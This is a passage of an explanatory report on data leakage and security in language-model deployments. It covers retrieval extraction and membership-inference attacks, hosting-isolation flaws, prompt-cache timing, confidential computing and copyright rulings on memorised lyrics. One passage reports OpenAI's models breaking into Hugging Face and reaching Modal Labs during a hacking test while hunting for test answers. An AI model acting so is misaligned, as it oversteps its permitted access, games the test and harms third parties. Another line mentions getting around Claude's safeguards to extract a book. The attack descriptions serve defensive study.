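Retrieval also made the model leak less of its training data. GPT-Neo 1.3B had trained on the Enron emails. Given the beginnings of 1,000 of them without retrieval, it closely reproduced the rest of 213. With unrelated documents in the prompt, that number fell to between 33 and 70. Adding random characters instead left it close to 213, so the longer prompt alone doesn't explain the drop. The model seems to rely on the retrieved text rather than what it memorised, which protects the developer's training data but puts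 the customer's documents at risk.

Attacks have since become much more thorough. Coşğun, Küpçü and colleagues (2026), in *SNAPRAG*, built five systems with 1,000 documents each and attacked them automatically, without knowing which models they used. They counted a document as recovered if the copy was sufficiently similar to it, even if some words differed. They also repeated the attack with Llama Guard 3, a safety filter, checking every prompt and answer:

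| Documents and model | Queries | Recovered | Recovered despite the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical questions, Llama 3.2 3B | 2,000 | 69.7% | 58.0% |
| Wikipedia, Phi-3.5-mini | 2,000 | 68.5% | 50.7% |
| General web text, Llama 3.2 3B | 2,000 | 79.3% | 75.3% |
| COVID-19 research, Llama 3.1 8B | 1,000 | 92.1% | 91.8% |
| Scientific papers, Llama 3.1 8B | 1,000 | 96.9% | 96.3% |

The Llama Guard filter blocked 40.8% of the queries to the Wikipedia system but only 1.2% of those to the scientific papers system. It screens mainly for harmful content, and a request to copy a scientific abstract isn't obviously harmful.

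These systems were small and used small models. Even in the best case, the attack needed slightly more than one query per document, so copying a store of a million letters would take over a million queries, which a host could notice. In *ALDEN*, Lyu, He and colleagues (2026) also describe earlier attacks as typically recovering little data and having limited practical effect, though they were introducing their own attack and so had a reason to stress the weaknesses of others. *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that researchers have used such different set-ups that their results are hard to compare.

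### Files uploaded to custom versions of ChatGPT

On a commercial service, the software around the model can leak more than the model does. OpenAI lets customers build customised versions of ChatGPT, called GPTs, and upload files for them to use. Shen, Shen and colleagues (2025) found in *When GPT Spills the Tea* that about 155,000 of the 651,022 GPTs they catalogued had such files.

Researchers tested a random sample of 450 GPTs with files. They could download original files from 284 of the 296 that had a code-running tool switched on, and from none of the 154 that didn't. OpenAI had blocked ordinary users from downloading the files, but a flaw in its access controls let the tool bypass the block.

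The service also sent users' browsers the full text of files that a GPT had looked up, without displaying it on the page. This exposed 55.3% of the files in the GPTs the researchers tested, without the model having to repeat anything.

The researchers examined 566 downloaded files and found that 28.8% were copyrighted. These included books from Springer and Elsevier, internal documents from a listed company, and training materials for certification exams that cost over $2,000. OpenAI acknowledged the researchers' report.

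### Testing whether a document is in the store

Someone who already has a document may only want to know whether the store contains it. If the document is a patient's letter, its presence in the store shows that the person was a patient there.

In *Riddle Me This! Stealthy Membership Inference for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Naseh, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested whether a retrieval system held a particular document by asking it ordinary questions. A language model reads the target document and writes 30 yes-or-no questions that should be hard to answer without it. Each question also mentions the document's topic so that the system's search will find it. The attacker adds a point for each correct answer, subtracts a penalty for each "I don't know", and divides the total by 30.

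With an illustrative penalty of 0.5 per unanswered question, a system that has the document might get 27 of 30 questions right and fail to answer one, scoring (27 − 0.5)/30 = 0.88. A system without it might get 15 right and fail to answer ten, scoring (15 − 5)/30 = 0.33. The attacker uses documents known to be absent from the system to set a threshold between the two scores.

The researchers tried this on three collections of scientific and medical documents, using 1,000 that were in the store and 1,000 that weren't. The table shows the share of stored documents that the test identified at a false positive rate of 1%:

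| Model | Nutrition and medicine | COVID-19 research | Scientific papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 14B | 89.7% | 51.9% | 88.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.7% | 29.2% | 67.2% |
| Command-R 7B | 83.3% | 29.7% | 90.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 61.6% | 25.9% | 76.0% |

These results are more convincing than those of many membership tests on training data because the researchers chose both groups at random from the same collection and removed near-duplicates. A difference in date between the groups can't explain the results. The test works less well when the model can answer the questions from general knowledge, so private letters are probably easier to detect than published research.

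The whole test cost less than two cents per document, and its questions look normal. A detector built on GPT-4o flagged 1.2% of them, compared with 92.8% of the queries from a rival test that asks the system to fill in missing words. The rival test sometimes identified more documents when its queries weren't blocked.

*Five Queries Are Enough* (2026) reduces the number of queries to five. It checks whether the document supports an answer, rather than how similar the two are. For example, a document that says "500 mg twice daily" supports the answer "1 g per day", even though the wording is different.

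### Why fine-tuning leaks more than pretraining

Fine-tuning gives each record much more influence on the model than pretraining does. If the hospital fine-tunes on 10,000 letters of similar length, each letter makes up one ten-thousandth of the training text. A 500-token letter in a pretraining set of 10 trillion tokens would make up one part in 20 billion. The hospital would also probably train on each letter several times, and Hayes and colleagues found that repeated passes make training texts considerably easier to detect.

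Fine-tuning often makes the attacker's comparison easier, too. With LiRA, the attacker trains many models to estimate how the target would behave without a record. If the hospital fine-tuned a public model, the attacker can instead download that model, which was not trained on the hospital's letters, and compare the target with it.

The obvious way to test whether a text was in the fine-tuning data is to compare the model's average loss on it before and after fine-tuning. Chen, Du and colleagues found that a few words can distort this average (*Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*, 2026). For example, a model fine-tuned on hospital letters will predict the hospital's standard phrases much better than before, even in letters it has never seen.

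Their attack therefore slides a short window along the text and counts how often the fine-tuned model has the lower total loss. In this invented example, each number is the amount by which fine-tuning reduced the loss on one token:

| Text | Reduction for each token | Average | Two-token windows with a reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the training data | 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.3, −0.1, 0.2 | 0.13 | 5 of 5 |
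| Not in the training data | −0.2, −0.1, 5.0, −0.3, −0.1, −0.2 | 0.68 | 2 of 5 |

One standard phrase gives the second text the higher average, but it can affect only two of the five windows. The real attack combines ten window sizes, from 2 to 40 tokens.

Chen and colleagues tested it on eleven data sets, including news articles, Amazon reviews and Reddit posts, with 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members from each. On one set of AI-written educational texts, they compared several models:

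| Fine-tuned model | Members found at 1% false positives | At 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| Mamba 1.4B | 4.8% | 0.4% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 13.5% | 2.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 46.7% | 19.3% |
| GPT-J 6B | 56.6% | 20.9% |

Comparing average losses found only 12.6% of members for GPT-J at a false positive rate of 1%. If 1% of the texts an attacker checks are members, about two-thirds of the texts that the new attack flags at the stricter setting would be members, so a positive result against GPT-J is fairly strong evidence of membership.

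The attack needs the model's loss on every token of a text the attacker supplies. Anyone with the model file can calculate this, and so can users of some self-hosted services, but the major commercial interfaces return far less. The attack also works best when the comparison model is the exact one the customer started from. When the target was Pythia 2.8B, comparing it with GPT-J instead reduced the share of members found to 4.4%.

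### Explanations that show training records

Some explanation methods justify an answer by showing the training records that influenced it most. A record's influence is how much the model's loss on the query increases when the record is left out of training. These explanations expose the records themselves, as does a kernel model that stores its training examples.

Some explanations of a model's answer include the training records that strongly influenced it. A training record usually has a strong influence on the model's answer about that same record, so an attacker can submit someone's record and check whether the explanation includes it. If it does, the record was certainly in the training data. *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (Shokri, Strobel and Zick, 2019) tested this attack on logistic regressions trained on about 2,000 records each.

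With five records shown per answer, this worked for 63% of the hospital patients in one data set and 21% of the people in a data set on income. The risk varied considerably between groups:

| Data set and group | Share of the data | Share revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital, children under 10 | 0.2% | 100% |
| Hospital, African American patients | 19% | 66% |
| Hospital, Caucasian patients | 75% | 62% |
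| Income, Asian or Pacific Islander people | 3% | 40% |
| Income, Black people | 10% | 16% |
| Income, people under 20 | 5% | 1% |

Unusual records tend to influence the model more, so small groups are often more exposed. But young people were very safe in the income data, because almost none of them earned over $50,000 and the model could predict this without relying on any one person's record. The figure for young children comes from only about four records in each of ten runs.

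The researchers also tried to recover records without already having any. Their method looks for queries that the records already found don't influence, so the service has to show a new one. Each record found uses up one dimension of the search, so the number of inputs limits how many records the method can find. It recovered 99.4% of 1,800 images of dogs and fish, which had 2,048 inputs each, but only 4.6% of the income records, which had 104 inputs each, and 4.0% of the hospital records, which had 127.

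### Controlling what reaches the prompt and the answer

The most dependable way to protect a document store is to check the user's access rights before the search. The hospital can label every chunk with the people who may read it, so that the system searches only the chunks that the user may see. If the patient's letter never enters the prompt, no wording of the question can make the model repeat it. Telling the model to keep the letter confidential is much weaker protection, because the letter is still in the prompt.

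Access checks don't help if every user may consult a document but none may copy it, as with a licensed textbook. An output filter could limit quotation by blocking long matches with the passages the system has just inserted into the prompt. Attackers could still collect the information in paraphrase. The filter also wouldn't block answers to the yes-or-no questions that Naseh and colleagues used, since those answers quote nothing.

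Zeng and colleagues tried summarising the retrieved passages before giving them to the model. Summaries that could reword the text roughly halved the leakage from untargeted prompts. Summarising did little against targeted prompts, and even increased the leakage of personal information from the Enron emails, perhaps because a good summary keeps the important details. Retrieving only passages very close to the question also reduced leaks, but a strict limit made the answers worse.

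### Fine-tuning with less leakage

Chen and colleagues compared three ways to protect fine-tuning data: differential privacy; LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model; and SOFT, which paraphrases the most influential training texts. LoRA's "rank" controls how many parameters it adds.

The table shows the results for Pythia 2.8B on the educational texts. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better:

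| Fine-tuning method | Members found at 1% false positives | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 14.6% | 3.49 |
| Differential privacy, ε = 8 | 7.8% | 3.85 |
| Differential privacy, ε = 4 | 4.2% | 4.68 |
| Differential privacy, ε = 1 | 1.9% | 4.77 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 4.8% | 3.82 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 1.8% | 3.93 |
| SOFT | 1.2% | 3.48 |

Random guessing would find 1% of members. Differential privacy with ε = 1 reduced the attack's success to nearly that rate but raised perplexity by 37%, while SOFT protected members slightly better without raising perplexity.

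Only differential privacy limits what future attacks could find. Chen and colleagues cite work suggesting that LoRA is not a reliable defence when researchers compare models that perform equally well. SOFT paraphrases text to hide its exact wording, but a model trained on a paraphrased letter may still learn the patient's diagnosis.

Differential privacy usually protects individual records rather than people. If a patient has ten letters in the training data, a guarantee of ε = 1 for each letter becomes ε = 10 for the patient, which provides almost no privacy guarantee. The hospital could avoid this by treating all of a patient's letters as one record, but it would need to add more noise.

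### Deleting a record

Suppose a patient asks the hospital to remove a letter. If the letter is in a document store, the hospital deletes its chunks and their embeddings, and later searches can't find them. The model needs no retraining, because its parameters never depended on the store. The hospital still has to find other copies, for example in backups, saved answers and logs of old prompts.

The hospital cannot simply delete the letter from a fine-tuned model, because training on the letter changed many parameters slightly and training on other letters changed the same parameters again. The sure way to remove its influence is to fine-tune the original model again without it. That may be affordable for 10,000 letters, but doing it after every deletion request would soon become expensive. If the letter was in the original model's pretraining data, the developer would have to repeat a far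 larger training run.

Developers can instead try machine unlearning, which means adjusting the finished model until it behaves as if it had never been trained on the letter. This costs less, but success is hard to verify because a model that no longer repeats a text may still store it, as GPT-3.5-turbo did after chat training.

A hospital that expects such requests can limit fine-tuning to material it won't have to withdraw, such as its guidelines, and keep patients' letters in the store.

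## What the hosting company and its other customers can reach

A document store makes it easy to delete a patient's letter, but the company hosting the store can read the letter until it is deleted. The company can also read the model's weights and every question the clinics send. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) points out that prompts, answers and weights are all unencrypted in an ordinary server's memory while a language model runs.

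A host can learn much more about a model than a customer who sends queries, because the host can copy the model file. A model with 7 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 14 gigabytes. Copying it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about two minutes, whereas no known series of queries would recover it. The host could also run the membership tests that require the model file.

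The restrictions on the hosting company come mostly from its contract with the hospital, which can bar it from copying the model, keeping the clinics' questions or training on them. Health privacy law adds duties for patient records. But copying a file leaves the original unchanged, so the hospital might never learn of a breach.

### Other customers' models on Replicate and Hugging Face

Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most large models, are expensive, so hosts share them among customers. Wiz, a cloud security company, found that AI hosts tend to run customers' models in containers, which isolate programs that share an operating system. It also found that containers from different customers often share a GPU.

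Hosting uploaded models is risky because a model file can contain code as well as numbers. One common file format, pickle, can include instructions that run as soon as the host opens the file. A host that accepts such files may therefore run an uploader's code alongside other customers' models.

Wiz's researchers tested two hosts by uploading their own malicious models, and published the results in 2024. One host was Replicate, a company that runs models for developers. Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models* describes a flaw there that could have exposed every customer's prompts and results. An attacker could also have queried customers' private models and changed the answers. If the hospital had used Replicate, an intruder might have read a patient's blood values and changed the model's answer from "pneumonia" to "bronchitis".

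The researchers demonstrated the flaw on a second account of their own, and Wiz reported that no customer data was compromised. Replicate engineers nickstenning, philandstuff and zeke explained the cause in *Shared network vulnerability disclosure*. Uploaded models shared a network with a trusted Replicate program, whose internal traffic wasn't encrypted. The engineers had known they needed to encrypt it, but believed the models were isolated well enough to give them time to do it.

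Wiz reported the flaw in January 2024. Replicate fixed it on 2 February by removing the models' privileged network access, and has encrypted all internal traffic from its model containers since 20 February. Replicate found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw or that anyone but Wiz had known about it.

Wiz found that a model uploaded to Hugging Face, which hosts many public models as well as private ones, could have given an intruder access to other customers' models. The intruder could have copied the model files exactly, without querying the models. In a separate service for hosting applications, the researchers could read and overwrite other customers' software packages.

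Hugging Face said it had resolved all the issues. It still accepts pickle files because many developers use them. It had considered banning them but chose to scan them, label dangerous ones and strengthen the barriers around the machines that run them. It also promotes Safetensors, a format that stores a model's numbers without code.

### Later flaws and a real intrusion

After these repairs, *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage* (Ben Sasson and Riancho, 2025), presented at a security conference, described further isolation flaws at Replicate, at the cloud company DigitalOcean and in Nvidia software that many hosts use to give containers access to GPUs. The companies fixed them. The researchers advised hosts not to rely on containers alone, and to add stronger barriers such as virtual machines, which give each customer a separate operating system.

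An attacker can sometimes steal a customer's models without breaking the isolation between customers. *ModeLeak*, by Unit 42 at the security company Palo Alto Networks, considers a customer of Google's Vertex AI service who downloads a poisoned model from a public collection and deploys it. The attacker could then have used that model to steal the customer's other models, including adapters, the added parameters that LoRA trains. If a hospital had trained an adapter on its records, the adapter would contain most of what the model had learned from them.

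In July 2026, an intruder got into Hugging Face through an uploaded data set rather than a model. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the intruder accessed a limited set of internal data sets and several credentials that the company's services used. The company found no tampering with public models, but when it published the disclosure it was still checking whether the intruder had reached customer data. It closed the entry point, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials.

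Five days later, OpenAI (2026) said that its models had caused the intrusion during an internal test of their hacking abilities. Fortune (2026) reported that Modal Labs, another company that runs customers' AI programs, had also detected access by OpenAI's agent. The models were looking for answers to the test, but an intruder seeking customers' secrets could have started from the same weaknesses.

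### What response times reveal about other customers

Customers can also learn about one another without breaking into anything. A language model calculates a set of intermediate numbers for each token in a prompt. With prompt caching, the service reuses those numbers when a later prompt begins with the same text, so the answer starts sooner. If all customers share one cache, an unusually fast response suggests that someone else recently sent a prompt with the same beginning.

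For example, a company might suspect that a rival has obtained its draft contract and is asking a chatbot about it. The company could send the contract's opening pages to the same service and time the response.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, checked 17 providers for shared caches in September and October 2024. They sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters from one account, then sent a prompt with the same first 95% from another account and measured the delay before the first token. They compared 250 of these delays with 250 for entirely new prompts. They reported a cache only if a difference at least as large as the one they measured had less than a 1 in 100 million chance of arising without a cache.

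Researchers detected caching at eight providers. Seven of them, including OpenAI, Microsoft's Azure and Replicate, shared at least one model's cache among all customers. The caches for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku were shared only within a customer's organisation, as the companies had documented.

An attacker has to guess the text first, and short texts gave almost no signal. Gu and colleagues tried to reconstruct unknown prompts one token at a time but failed, because they couldn't reliably detect a single extra matching token and one wrong guess would spoil all later ones. They also couldn't simply repeat a measurement, because their own query might have put the text in the cache. Prompts built from a known template, with only a name or a date to guess, might be easier to attack.

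The delays also show that text-embedding-3-small, an embedding model OpenAI sells, is almost certainly a decoder. OpenAI had not said which kind of transformer (the design behind nearly all language models) it was. In a decoder, each token's intermediate numbers depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the numbers for the beginning of a prompt can be reused when only the end changes, whereas in an encoder changing any word changes all the numbers. OpenAI's model responded faster when a prompt shared only its beginning with an earlier one, which is consistent with reuse in a decoder.

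At least five providers made changes after the researchers contacted them, and OpenAI stopped sharing the embedding model's cache between organisations. Giving each user a separate cache removes the privacy problem and keeps much of the speed, since different users rarely send long prompts that begin identically. But a user can still learn about the model's design by comparing the delays for two of their own prompts. A provider would have to turn caching off or delay the answers it speeds up to prevent this.

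### How confidential computing keeps the host out

Better isolation protects the hospital from other customers but leaves the host able to read everything. Confidential computing is meant to exclude the host as well, by having the processor enforce a boundary that the host's own software can't cross. The protected area is called a trusted execution environment, or secure enclave. For the hospital's model, it would work like this:

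1. The hospital's program runs in a virtual machine whose memory the processor encrypts. The key stays inside the processor, so the host's operating system sees only scrambled data. Recent Nvidia GPUs extend the protection to the GPU and its connections.
2. As the virtual machine starts, the processor calculates a fingerprint of the software it loads, known as a measurement. Changing even one character of the software would produce a different fingerprint.
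3. The processor signs the fingerprint with a secret key whose authenticity its manufacturer vouches for. The GPU produces a signed report of its own. This evidence is called an attestation.
4. The hospital, which has uploaded its model only in encrypted form, checks the signatures and compares the fingerprint with the one it expects. If they match, it sends the decryption key over a connection that ends inside the protected machine.

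If the host had altered the software to save a copy of each question, the fingerprint wouldn't match and the hospital would withhold the key. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) describes this as separating who runs the chip from who secures it and who controls the data. The hospital no longer has to trust the cloud company with its secrets, but it must trust Intel, AMD or Nvidia.

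An attestation identifies the software but doesn't show that it is safe. If the hospital's program wrote patients' names to an unprotected log, its attestation would still be valid. The clinics can check that the hospital's program is running, but they don't know what it does with their questions unless someone they trust has inspected it.

### What the protection costs

Estimates of the slowdown for language models range from about 1% to nearly 40%. On Nvidia's H100, Chrapek and Copik (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured a loss of 4–8% in throughput, the number of tokens produced per second. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, found larger losses with the same GPU on Google's cloud. Asad and Grunseid tested the newer B200:

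| Study | What ran | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and Copik | Language models on an H100 | 4–8% |
| Wang and colleagues | Mistral 7B on an H100 | 15.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3 30B on an H100 | 17.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | A 229-billion-parameter model on four B200s, tuned | About 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | The same model on eight B200s, tuned | About 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, software as shipped | 35–39% |
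| Asad and Grunseid | Training on eight B200s | 10–13% |

Wang and colleagues report throughput losses of 17.7% and 21.1% for their two models. Their figures differ from the table's because they divide the lost throughput by the protected machine's speed, while the table uses the ordinary machine's speed. Users also waited 22% longer for the first token from Mistral and 28% longer from Qwen.

Most of the extra time goes on communication, because the GPU calculates almost as fast as before. Each command from the main processor to the GPU travels through an encrypted channel, which adds about 12 millionths of a second. In one of Asad and Grunseid's tests, each step of text generation involved about 181 commands. When the software sent them separately, the protected machine took 2.4 times as long as the ordinary one. Recording all the commands in advance and sending them as a single batch reduced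 the extra time to 4%.

Larger batches also spread the fixed overhead over more tokens. Chrapek and Copik found that the slowdown shrank as batches and inputs grew, and *EnclaveX* (2026) reports the same pattern on Nvidia's H200. A host that has tuned its software for this kind of machine can therefore probably keep the loss of capacity to a few percent, while one that just switches the protection on may lose a third. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which may have a commercial interest in low figures, but they compared the two modes on the same machine and published the bad results too.

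Several large services already use this kind of protection. Google Cloud rents out confidential virtual machines with H100s, and WhatsApp uses AMD's technology, according to *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*. Apple's Private Cloud Compute applies a similar principle to Apple's own servers. An iPhone sends a request only to a server that can prove it is running software Apple has published for inspection.

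### TEE.fail and the host's physical access

In October 2025, researchers from Purdue University and the Georgia Institute of Technology published TEE.fail, an attack that defeats these protections on current Intel and AMD server processors. An attacker needs physical access to the machine and less than $1,000 worth of equipment. SecurityWeek reported that an attacker could extract secret keys, including those that processors use to sign attestations.

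Losing an attestation key undermines the whole procedure. A dishonest host with such a key could run the hospital's software on an unprotected machine and sign a false report that the machine was protected. The hospital would check the signature, find it genuine and send the decryption key. The researchers showed that this also compromises Nvidia's protection, since an attacker can run AI programs unprotected and still pass Nvidia's checks.

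The chip makers replied that physical attacks of this type are outside their threat models, which set out the attackers a security product is meant to stop. Intel said in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the study didn't change this position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no fix.

That exclusion is reasonable if the hospital mainly fears hackers and other customers, who can't walk into the data centre. An intruder from a neighbouring container would still find the memory encrypted. But the exclusion is a serious gap if the hospital fears the host, which owns the building and employs the people who service the machines. The hospital then has to trust the host not to tamper with the hardware, even though it chose confidential computing to avoid trusting the host.

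How much this matters depends on the host. A large cloud company has guarded buildings and a lot to lose, and tampering would probably involve several employees. A small host that rents out a few servers from an unknown address offers much less assurance, and the hospital can't tell from a standard attestation which kind of host it is using. Researchers are working on ways to prove which company's data centre a processor is in. Such a proof would rule out the unknown address, but the hospital would still have to trust the company that runs the data centre.

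Some attacks don't need physical access. Tom's Hardware described one called Fabricked, in which a malicious host could alter the software that starts an AMD machine, then read protected memory and forge attestations. AMD can't exclude this attack from its threat model, which assumes that the host controls this software and may be hostile.

Another method, TDXRay, lets a host follow which parts of memory a protected Intel machine uses, without decrypting the contents. The pattern of memory use could give clues about the data if, for example, the program looks up a different table entry for each word. In a document also titled *TDXRay*, AMD treats similar observations of its own machines as known and out of scope. It advises developers to write programs whose behaviour doesn't depend on secret data, which is difficult for a program as large as a language model server.

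### Computing on data the host can't read

Cryptography can remove the need to trust the hardware. With homomorphic encryption, a clinic can encrypt a patient's data and send it to the host, which computes on the data without decrypting it. The result is also encrypted, and only the clinic has the key. The method handles addition and multiplication well, but a transformer also needs operations such as exponentials and comparisons, which programmers have to approximate with long series of additions and multiplications.

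In the simplest arrangement, encryption protects the clinic's data but not the hospital's model, because the host calculates with unencrypted parameters. To hide the model from the host, the hospital would have to encrypt the parameters too, which makes the calculation even slower.

Secure multiparty computation divides the work among several companies, so that none of them sees the data. One common method, additive secret sharing, splits each number into random-looking parts. Suppose two servers count only from 0 to 999 and start again at 0 after 999. To hide the number 39, the clinic picks a random number, 572, for server A and gives server B 467, because 572 + 467 = 1,039, which wraps round to 39. Either share alone is just a random number and reveals nothing. The clinic hides a second number, 12, in the same way:

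| | Server A | Server B | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| First number | 572 | 467 | 39 |
| Second number | 655 | 357 | 12 |
| Sum | 227 | 824 | 51 |

Each server adds its own two shares, and the clinic combines the results to get the sum, 51. The servers never learn 39, 12 or 51. Multiplying by a number that everyone knows is just as easy, because each server multiplies its own share by that number.

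Multiplying two hidden numbers takes more work, and a model whose weights are also secret needs a great many such multiplications. Suppose the servers want to multiply a hidden weight, 3, by the hidden value 39. They use two random numbers prepared in advance, say 5 and 11, and their product, 55, all of which are also split into shares. The servers reveal only the differences, 3 − 5 = −2 and 39 − 11 = 28, which say nothing about the originals because 5 and 11 are random and secret. The product is then

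55 + (−2 × 11) + (28 × 5) + (−2 × 28) = 117,

which is 3 × 39. Each server can calculate its part from its own shares and the two revealed differences. But the servers have to exchange messages for each round of multiplications, and a transformer needs billions of multiplications for every token.

Published systems of this kind are slow. PUMA, a 2023 system that divides the work among three servers, took about five minutes to produce one token with the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. At that rate, a 100-token answer would take more than eight hours, while an ordinary GPU would need a few seconds. THOR, a homomorphic encryption system from 2024, took about ten minutes on one GPU to process 128 tokens with BERT-base, which has only about 110 million parameters. Newer systems may well be faster, but they would have to be several thousand times faster to compete with confidential computing on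 speed.

Secret sharing also depends on the servers not working together. If the hospital rented both from the same cloud company, that company could add the shares and read everything.

None of these protections limits what the model's answers reveal, so customers can still recover a simple model's weights or extract a memorised novel. Encryption can also interfere with other defences. If the host can't read the queries, it can't check them for signs of distillation, so the owner has to run its detector inside the protected machine. With homomorphic encryption, only the customer can decrypt the answer, so an ordinary output filter would have no readable text to check.

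## Copyright and data protection law on training data held in a model

Encrypting a model hides its contents from the host, but it doesn't change the owner's legal duties. If a model's parameters count as a copy of a song, storing the model may infringe copyright even if nobody asks it for the song. If they count as a patient's personal data, the patient may be able to demand that the hospital that owns the model erase some of that data. European courts and regulators have given conflicting answers to both questions.

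### Nine songs in ChatGPT

GEMA, which licenses music for songwriters and publishers, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine German songs, including "Atemlos" and "Über den Wolken". Munich Regional Court I largely ruled in GEMA's favour on 11 November 2025. Nobody disputed that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 and GPT-4o on the lyrics, according to the judgment, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (LG München I, 2025).

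GEMA's lawyers had asked ChatGPT simple questions, such as what a song's lyrics were or how its chorus went. ChatGPT answered without searching the web, and its answers contained recognisable parts of the songs, mixed with errors. For GPT-4o, the lawyers used custom chatbots whose instructions described the chatbots as experts who knew all song lyrics.

The passages were short. The copyright scholar Andres Guadamuz wrote on the blog TechnoLlama that ChatGPT had reproduced 25 words in a row from "36 Grad", just over 70 words of "Über den Wolken" and as few as 15 words of some other songs. Nasr and colleagues wouldn't have counted the shorter passages as memorised, because they required 50 matching tokens. But they were comparing outputs with nine terabytes of text, where a short match somewhere is quite likely, while GEMA compared each answer with the one song it had asked about.

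Cooper and colleagues' tests on new books give a rough idea of how unlikely a chance match is. Even the most predictable passages in those books had a typical probability of at most 38% per token. At that rate, a model would produce 20 correct tokens in a row (about 15 words) once in about 250 million attempts. Lyrics may be easier to guess than prose because choruses repeat and rhyme, but the court had good reason to rule out coincidence for the longer passages.

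### Why the court found copies in the parameters

EU copyright law covers reproduction "by any means and in any form". Under German case law, a reproduction is any physical fixation of a work that can make it perceptible to people, directly or with the help of a device. A vinyl record qualifies, even though people need a record player to hear the music.

OpenAI argued that its models contained no such fixation. It said the parameters reflect what a model has learned from all its training data, and no identifiable group of them represents a particular song. Earlier technologies always had an identifiable set of data for each work, even if in fragments. In OpenAI's view, the probability of a sequence of words arises only when the model processes a prompt and doesn't exist in the model itself.

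The court replied that the law doesn't require a separate set of data for each work. It compared the model to an MP3 file, which discards part of a recording, and to a type of JPEG that scatters an image's information through the file. It did not decide exactly how memorisation works, because it was enough that the models could reproduce the lyrics recognisably. Anyone with a screen could make the lyrics perceptible by asking the chatbot a simple question.

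OpenAI also accused GEMA of provoking the answers. To show how far a user can steer a chatbot, OpenAI wrote a prompt with 13 small tasks, including 6 × 6 and the surname of Germany's goalkeeper at the 2014 World Cup. The answers joined together to form two lines from "Atemlos" and two from "36 Grad". The court thought this example helped GEMA, whose own questions had contained no such tasks.

LG München I remarked that a copy can exist even if making it perceptible takes special knowledge, such as full access to the model's parameters. This could matter far beyond the songs in the case. Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised far more of *The Da Vinci Code* than anyone could realistically extract. Under the court's remark, all of the memorised text might count as a copy. Filtering the chatbot's answers wouldn't help, since the copy would still be in the model.

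### Why the text and data mining exception failed

The EU's copyright exception for text and data mining lets people copy lawfully accessible works for automated analysis, unless the rightsholder has opted out. OpenAI argued that this exception covers every part of training, including any copies left in the model.

The court divided the process into three phases: assembling the training data, training the model, and using it. It accepted that the exception applies to AI training and covers copies made in the first phase, because they serve the later analysis. Learning grammar or word meanings from a text doesn't infringe copyright even without the exception. But the exception doesn't cover copies of lyrics that remain in the parameters after training, because they don't serve any further analysis. OpenAI's statement that it hadn't designed its models to reproduce training data counted against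 it, because it meant that the copies weren't made for analysis. The two sides also disputed whether GEMA had validly opted out, but this reasoning applies either way.

The court added that if developers can't prevent memorisation with current technology, the exception doesn't cover training on copyrighted works. Guadamuz objected that memorisation doesn't always occur. Cooper and colleagues' tests on books support him, since even the largest models they tested had memorised little of most of the books. However, a developer can't easily tell in advance which works a model will memorise, and removing duplicate documents from the training data did little to prevent memorisation in Nasr and colleagues' tests.

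Several other defences failed too. For example, OpenAI relied on a separate exception for research organisations, but it hadn't claimed to meet the conditions for commercial organisations, such as reinvesting all profits in research. It also argued that rightsholders who put lyrics online had consented to their use, but the court held that they had no reason to expect this kind of use.

### Why OpenAI was liable for the answers

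OpenAI argued that the user who types a prompt makes the copy. The court held the operator liable because the operator controls the process, according to *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* (Meese, 2025). A user who provokes an output can take over that control, but asking a simple question isn't enough. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) adds that the court relied on OpenAI's choice of training data and its responsibility for the models' design. Guadamuz strongly disagrees with this part of the ruling.

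Courts could treat similar outputs differently depending on whether the prompt was simple or provoking. Ahmed and colleagues had to get around Claude 3.7 Sonnet's safeguards to extract *Harry Potter*, so a court might hold the user responsible for that copy. Gemini 2.5 Pro continued the book when asked directly, which looks more like GEMA's case. A company that builds a chatbot on someone else's model falls between the user and the model's developer, because it controls the service but didn't choose the training data or the model's design.

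The errors in the lyrics didn't protect OpenAI because, according to CMS's *GEMA v OpenAI*, altered versions still infringed if the original remained recognisable. GEMA lost only its claim that attributing altered lyrics to their authors violated the authors' personality rights.

The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the nine lyrics in its models and in their answers, or face fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. OpenAI must also disclose its revenue from the infringements and pay damages. Blocking the answers is fairly easy, and ChatGPT refused when Guadamuz asked it for the words of "Über den Wolken". Removing the lyrics from a model is much harder. OpenAI told the court that current research offers no way to make a model unlearn particular content, and that an order covering the model itself would force it to stop operating in Germany.

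The judgment isn't final. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists an appeal as pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court. GEMA can enforce the two bans in the meantime if it deposits €200,000 as security for each.

### Getty Images v Stability AI

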